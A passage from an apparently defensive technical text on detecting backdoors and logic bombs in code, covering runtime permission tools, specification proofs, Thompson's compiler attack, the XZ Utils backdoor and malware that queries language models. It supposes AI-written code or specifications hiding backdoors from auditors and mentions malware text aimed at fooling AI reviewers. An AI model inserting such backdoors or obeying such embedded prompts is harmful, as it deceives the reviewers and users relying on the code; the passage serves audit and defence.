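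Forced execution also cannot supply missing inputs, such as a decryption key or a file on a server that no longer responds. It shows only what the code does, so someone still has to know what the right result would have been, as with the navigation app's long route.

### Code that is not in the analysed file

Harmful code may arrive only when the program runs, for example as a download. TriggerScope cannot fully analyse code loaded at run time, native code, commands passed to the operating system, or functions chosen by name through reflection. Native code is in the package, and the best current language models can read much of it, as the tests on compiled programs showed. A function called through reflection may also be in the package, but its name may not be. Downloaded code is not in the package, so a better tool for analysing the package would not find it.

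Song and colleagues traced most of PRAXIS's misses to content loaded at run time. Such content may also disappear before anyone can analyse it. In February 2026 the security company ESET analysed PromptSpy, a family of Android spyware, and a related app that probably led victims to it. The related app requests a settings file from a server. The file contains a link to another app, which the victim is told is an update. The server was offline when ESET examined the related app, so the researchers could not determine which file the link had led to. PromptSpy's own installer is easier to analyse because its package contains the spyware as a data file. A scanner would find the spyware if it opened every file in the package rather than examining only the installer's bytecode.

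An auditor who sees a loader can ask what it loads and from where. If the program has a legitimate reason to download code, the team can require the loader to accept only files with a fingerprint that reviewers have approved, so any later change to a file would need another review. If the program has no such reason, the team can reject the loader.

### Limiting permissions at run time

A team can also limit the damage from malicious code it has failed to find. GoLeash and Deno do this for server programs by blocking operations not on a list. Fasano, Guerra and colleagues tried a similar idea on phones in *A Dynamic Approach to Defuse Logic Bombs in Android Applications*. An Android app normally keeps a permission once the user grants it, so an app that needs the permission for a legitimate feature can later use it for something else. Their tool ties each permission to the place in the app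 where the user granted it. If the app uses the permission anywhere else, the tool pauses the app and asks the user again.

The researchers chose 70 apps at random from *TriggerZoo*, the collection of planted logic bombs, and tried to set off each bomb by hand.

| Result | Apps |
|---|---|
| The app would not run | 45 |
| The tool asked the user before the harmful code could use a permission | 16 |
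| The testers could not meet the trigger condition | 4 |
| The bomb closed the app | 3 |
| The bomb did other harm that needed no protected permission | 2 |

In one of the 16 successful cases, the user pressed a button to set a new wallpaper, and the app asked to read and send text messages. The mismatch made the request easy to refuse. Real users may be less careful than testers who know that the app contains a bomb. The sample is also small because 36 of the *TriggerZoo* apps failed for reasons unrelated to the tool, including ten in which the planted code declared its permissions incorrectly.

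Of the 21 logic bombs that went off, the tool missed the five that used no protected permission. Fasano and colleagues had expected this, since their tool monitors only the use of those permissions. It would also miss the soldiers' navigation app, which uses the phone's location exactly where the user has agreed to it. No one is present to answer a prompt when a billing service runs, so its rules must be set beforehand. Even a rule that limits the service to named hosts could not prevent misuse of an address it legitimately contacts.

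### Harm without a sensitive operation

Some backdoors do harm by returning a wrong answer, so they don't need permissions such as file or network access. A billing service might calculate a total of zero for one particular customer, or an access check might accept one unusual user name without a password.

TriggerScope counts a condition as a trigger only if it directly or indirectly controls a sensitive operation, and here there may be none. Even if the service later passes the wrong total to a payment provider, TriggerScope would not link the condition to that call, because it tracks a changed value only into later conditions, not into call arguments. Adding every calculation to the list of sensitive operations would catch these cases but also flag nearly every condition in the program.

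The condition itself is still visible, and so is the difference between its branches. To decide whether the difference is wrong, an auditor needs a statement of what the program should do from someone other than the author of the code. For the navigation app, a short one is enough. Let *r*(*x*, *d*) be the request that the app sends for journey *x* on date *d*. The date should make no difference:

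*r*(*x*, *d*₁) = *r*(*x*, *d*₂) for every journey *x* and all dates *d*₁ and *d*₂.

The backdoor violates this rule, even though the rule does not define a good route. A tester can look for violations by running the app with different clock settings. A cautious static analysis could sometimes prove that the rule holds by showing that no clock value affects the request, either directly or through a branch.

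The same rule would be wrong for a billing service, where tax rates and prices change on known dates. The specification for a billing service has to state how the total depends on the items, the customer's contract and the date. A *machine-checked proof* can then show that the code meets the specification for every possible input, including customers and dates that no tester would think to try. If a condition in the code produced a wrong total on 1 March 2027, the proof would fail.

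An AI system can supply a proof along with its code. A small program can check the proof step by step, so the auditor does not have to trust whoever wrote it. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that finds a proof or a counterexample for every program, but it does not rule out checking a finished proof.

A reviewer who relies on a proof that the code meets its specification has to trust the specification. If the AI system also wrote the specification, it could have included the backdoor as an intended exception. A program proved to compute every total correctly could still send customer records elsewhere, unless the specification limits what else the program may do. The proof also rests on assumptions about the libraries and the operating system, and a proof about source code does not cover how a compiler turns that code into a running program.

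### Backdoors that enter during the build

Ken Thompson's 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, describes how a compiled program can contain a backdoor that does not appear in its source code. In his example, a compiler recognises the source code of the login program and adds a secret password to the compiled version. The code that does this would still be visible in the compiler's own source, so Thompson added a second step. The compiler also recognises its own source, and when it compiles a new version of itself, it inserts the malicious code for both steps. The author can then delete that code from the source, and every later compiler built from the clean source with a compromised compiler will still contain it.

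Thompson showed that reading source code, however carefully, cannot establish what the compiled program does. The backdoor is still present in the compiled login program, where an analyst might find it, but a compromised compiler could also have altered the program she uses to read machine code.

*Reproducible builds* make tampering easier to detect. A build is reproducible if the same source, tools and settings always produce exactly the same file. Several people can then build the program on separate machines and compare the results with the published version. If one machine alters the program, its output will differ. But if everyone uses the same compromised compiler, their builds will all contain the same backdoor and still match.

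David A. Wheeler's method of *diverse double-compiling* uses a second compiler to deal with that case. Write *C*(*s*) for the program that compiler *C* produces from source *s*. Let *A* be the suspect compiler, *s* its published source and *T* an unrelated compiler. First use *T* to build a new compiler, *B* = *T*(*s*). *B* and *A* may contain different instructions, because different compilers translate the same source differently. But if *A* is honest, the two should behave the same way, so each should produce an identical file from the same source:

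*B*(*s*) = *A*(*s*).

If the build is reproducible and the files still differ, *A* may contain something that is not in its source. The test misses this only if *T* contains a matching trick. A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source, not that the source is harmless.

A real attack used the build process of XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found in most versions of Linux. Over about two years, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to the project and became one of its maintainers. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, released in early 2024, contained a backdoor whose compiled code was hidden in files that looked like test data. The script that added this code to the library during the build was in the downloadable release but not in the public repository.

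The script had its own guard conditions and acted only when someone was building the library for a common type of Linux computer, in the way major distributions build packages. Many developers who compiled the library themselves therefore got a clean version. On an affected machine, the backdoor waited for a remote login attempt and let anyone with a particular secret key run commands. An analyst who fully understood the key check still could not pass it without the key, although she could replace the check in her own copy to study what followed.

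Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached only test versions and a few frequently updated distributions.

Searching the library's ordinary source files for suspicious conditions would have missed this backdoor. Reproducible builds alone would not have exposed it, since everyone who built the same release in the same way would have got the same backdoored library. Comparing the release with the repository would have revealed the altered script, but releases often contain generated files missing from the repository, so a reviewer could have dismissed the difference. Building releases directly from the repository would remove that reason for dismissing it, but the disguised test files were in the repository too.

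An audit of AI-written changes should therefore include build scripts, build workflows and binary test files. An AI system asked to fix a rounding error has no reason to change any of them. If the team builds the program on a machine that the AI system cannot alter, an auditor can at least be confident that the program matches the source and scripts she reviewed. A trusted build does not help when a trigger in the prompt leads a model to write insecure code, because the build reproduces the flaw and the trigger was never in the project.

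### Programs that ask a language model what to do

Some programs contact a language model while they run and act on its output. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTSTEAL, which a Russian government-backed group used against Ukraine. The program is disguised as an image generator. In the background, it prompts an open model for Windows commands that collect information about the computer and copy the user's documents. It runs the commands without checking them and sends the results to the attackers. This was the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation.

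A static analysis of PROMPTSTEAL would not find the commands, because they do not exist until the model writes them. It would find the prompts, which describe in plain English what the commands are for. In this respect the program is easier to understand than one that downloads an unknown file.

A model can also supply the guard condition. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analysed a program for installing malware that sends a description of the computer to a language model and asks whether to go ahead. If *M* is the model, *q* the fixed question and *e* the description of the computer, the installation runs when

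*M*(*q*, *e*) = "yes".

TriggerScope's approach could in principle recover this expression, but it would not show which computers satisfy it. An auditor could try many descriptions, but the model may answer the same question differently next time, and the provider may replace the model. PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that Google found, always requests the newest release of a Gemini model, so test results could become outdated without any change to the program. If the model has a backdoor, a trigger in the description could also control the answer.

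Defenders can search files for prompts and access keys. In *LABScon25 Replay*, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro describe a search of a year's files on VirusTotal that found more than 7,000 containing keys for language-model services. Most were harmless programs whose developers had left a key in by mistake, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, so keys are weak evidence of malware. Searching for prompts and having a language model judge their intent was more useful, and led the researchers to MalTerminal, which uses GPT-4 to write either ransomware or code that gives an attacker remote control. There is no evidence that anyone used it in an attack, according to The Hacker News (2025).

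Either clue, a readable prompt or an API key, can be missing from the code. Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload* describes a variant of PROMPTSTEAL that stores its prompt in encoded form, so a search for ordinary English would not find it. PromptSpy, which asks Gemini how to keep itself open on different phones, has its prompt in the code but receives its key from a server. QUIETVAULT, another program in Google's list, uses AI tools already on the victim's computer to look for passwords and other secrets, so it may not need a key.

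A provider can cut off malware that depends on its commercial service, as Google did when it disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX. It cannot do this if the model runs on the victim's own machine.

A file can also contain a prompt aimed at the reviewer. FRUITSHELL, malware listed by Google Threat Intelligence Group, contains text intended to bypass security tools that use language models. An AI reviewer should therefore treat everything in the code as material to examine, never as an instruction.

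Programs that call a model while running still seem to be rare. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and found only 12 on its customers' computers. Unit 42's products detected all 12 by the usual methods, and the report concludes that AI changes how malware is written, not how it runs. But the data from customers' computers end in June 2025, the month Google identified PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL. The samples also included ordinary malware that only used an AI company's name, and the report does not describe any of the 12 as calling a model while running. The result is so far weak evidence about how well the usual methods detect programs that do.

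Many legitimate programs also call language models, so an auditor cannot reject every program that does. She can instead check what the program can do with the model's answer. If a billing service asks a model whether an invoice looks wrong and accepts only "yes" or "no", she can replace the model with a stand-in that returns each answer and inspect both branches. If the service runs whatever commands the model writes, she cannot list every possible command, and only the service's runtime permissions firmly limit what those commands can do.
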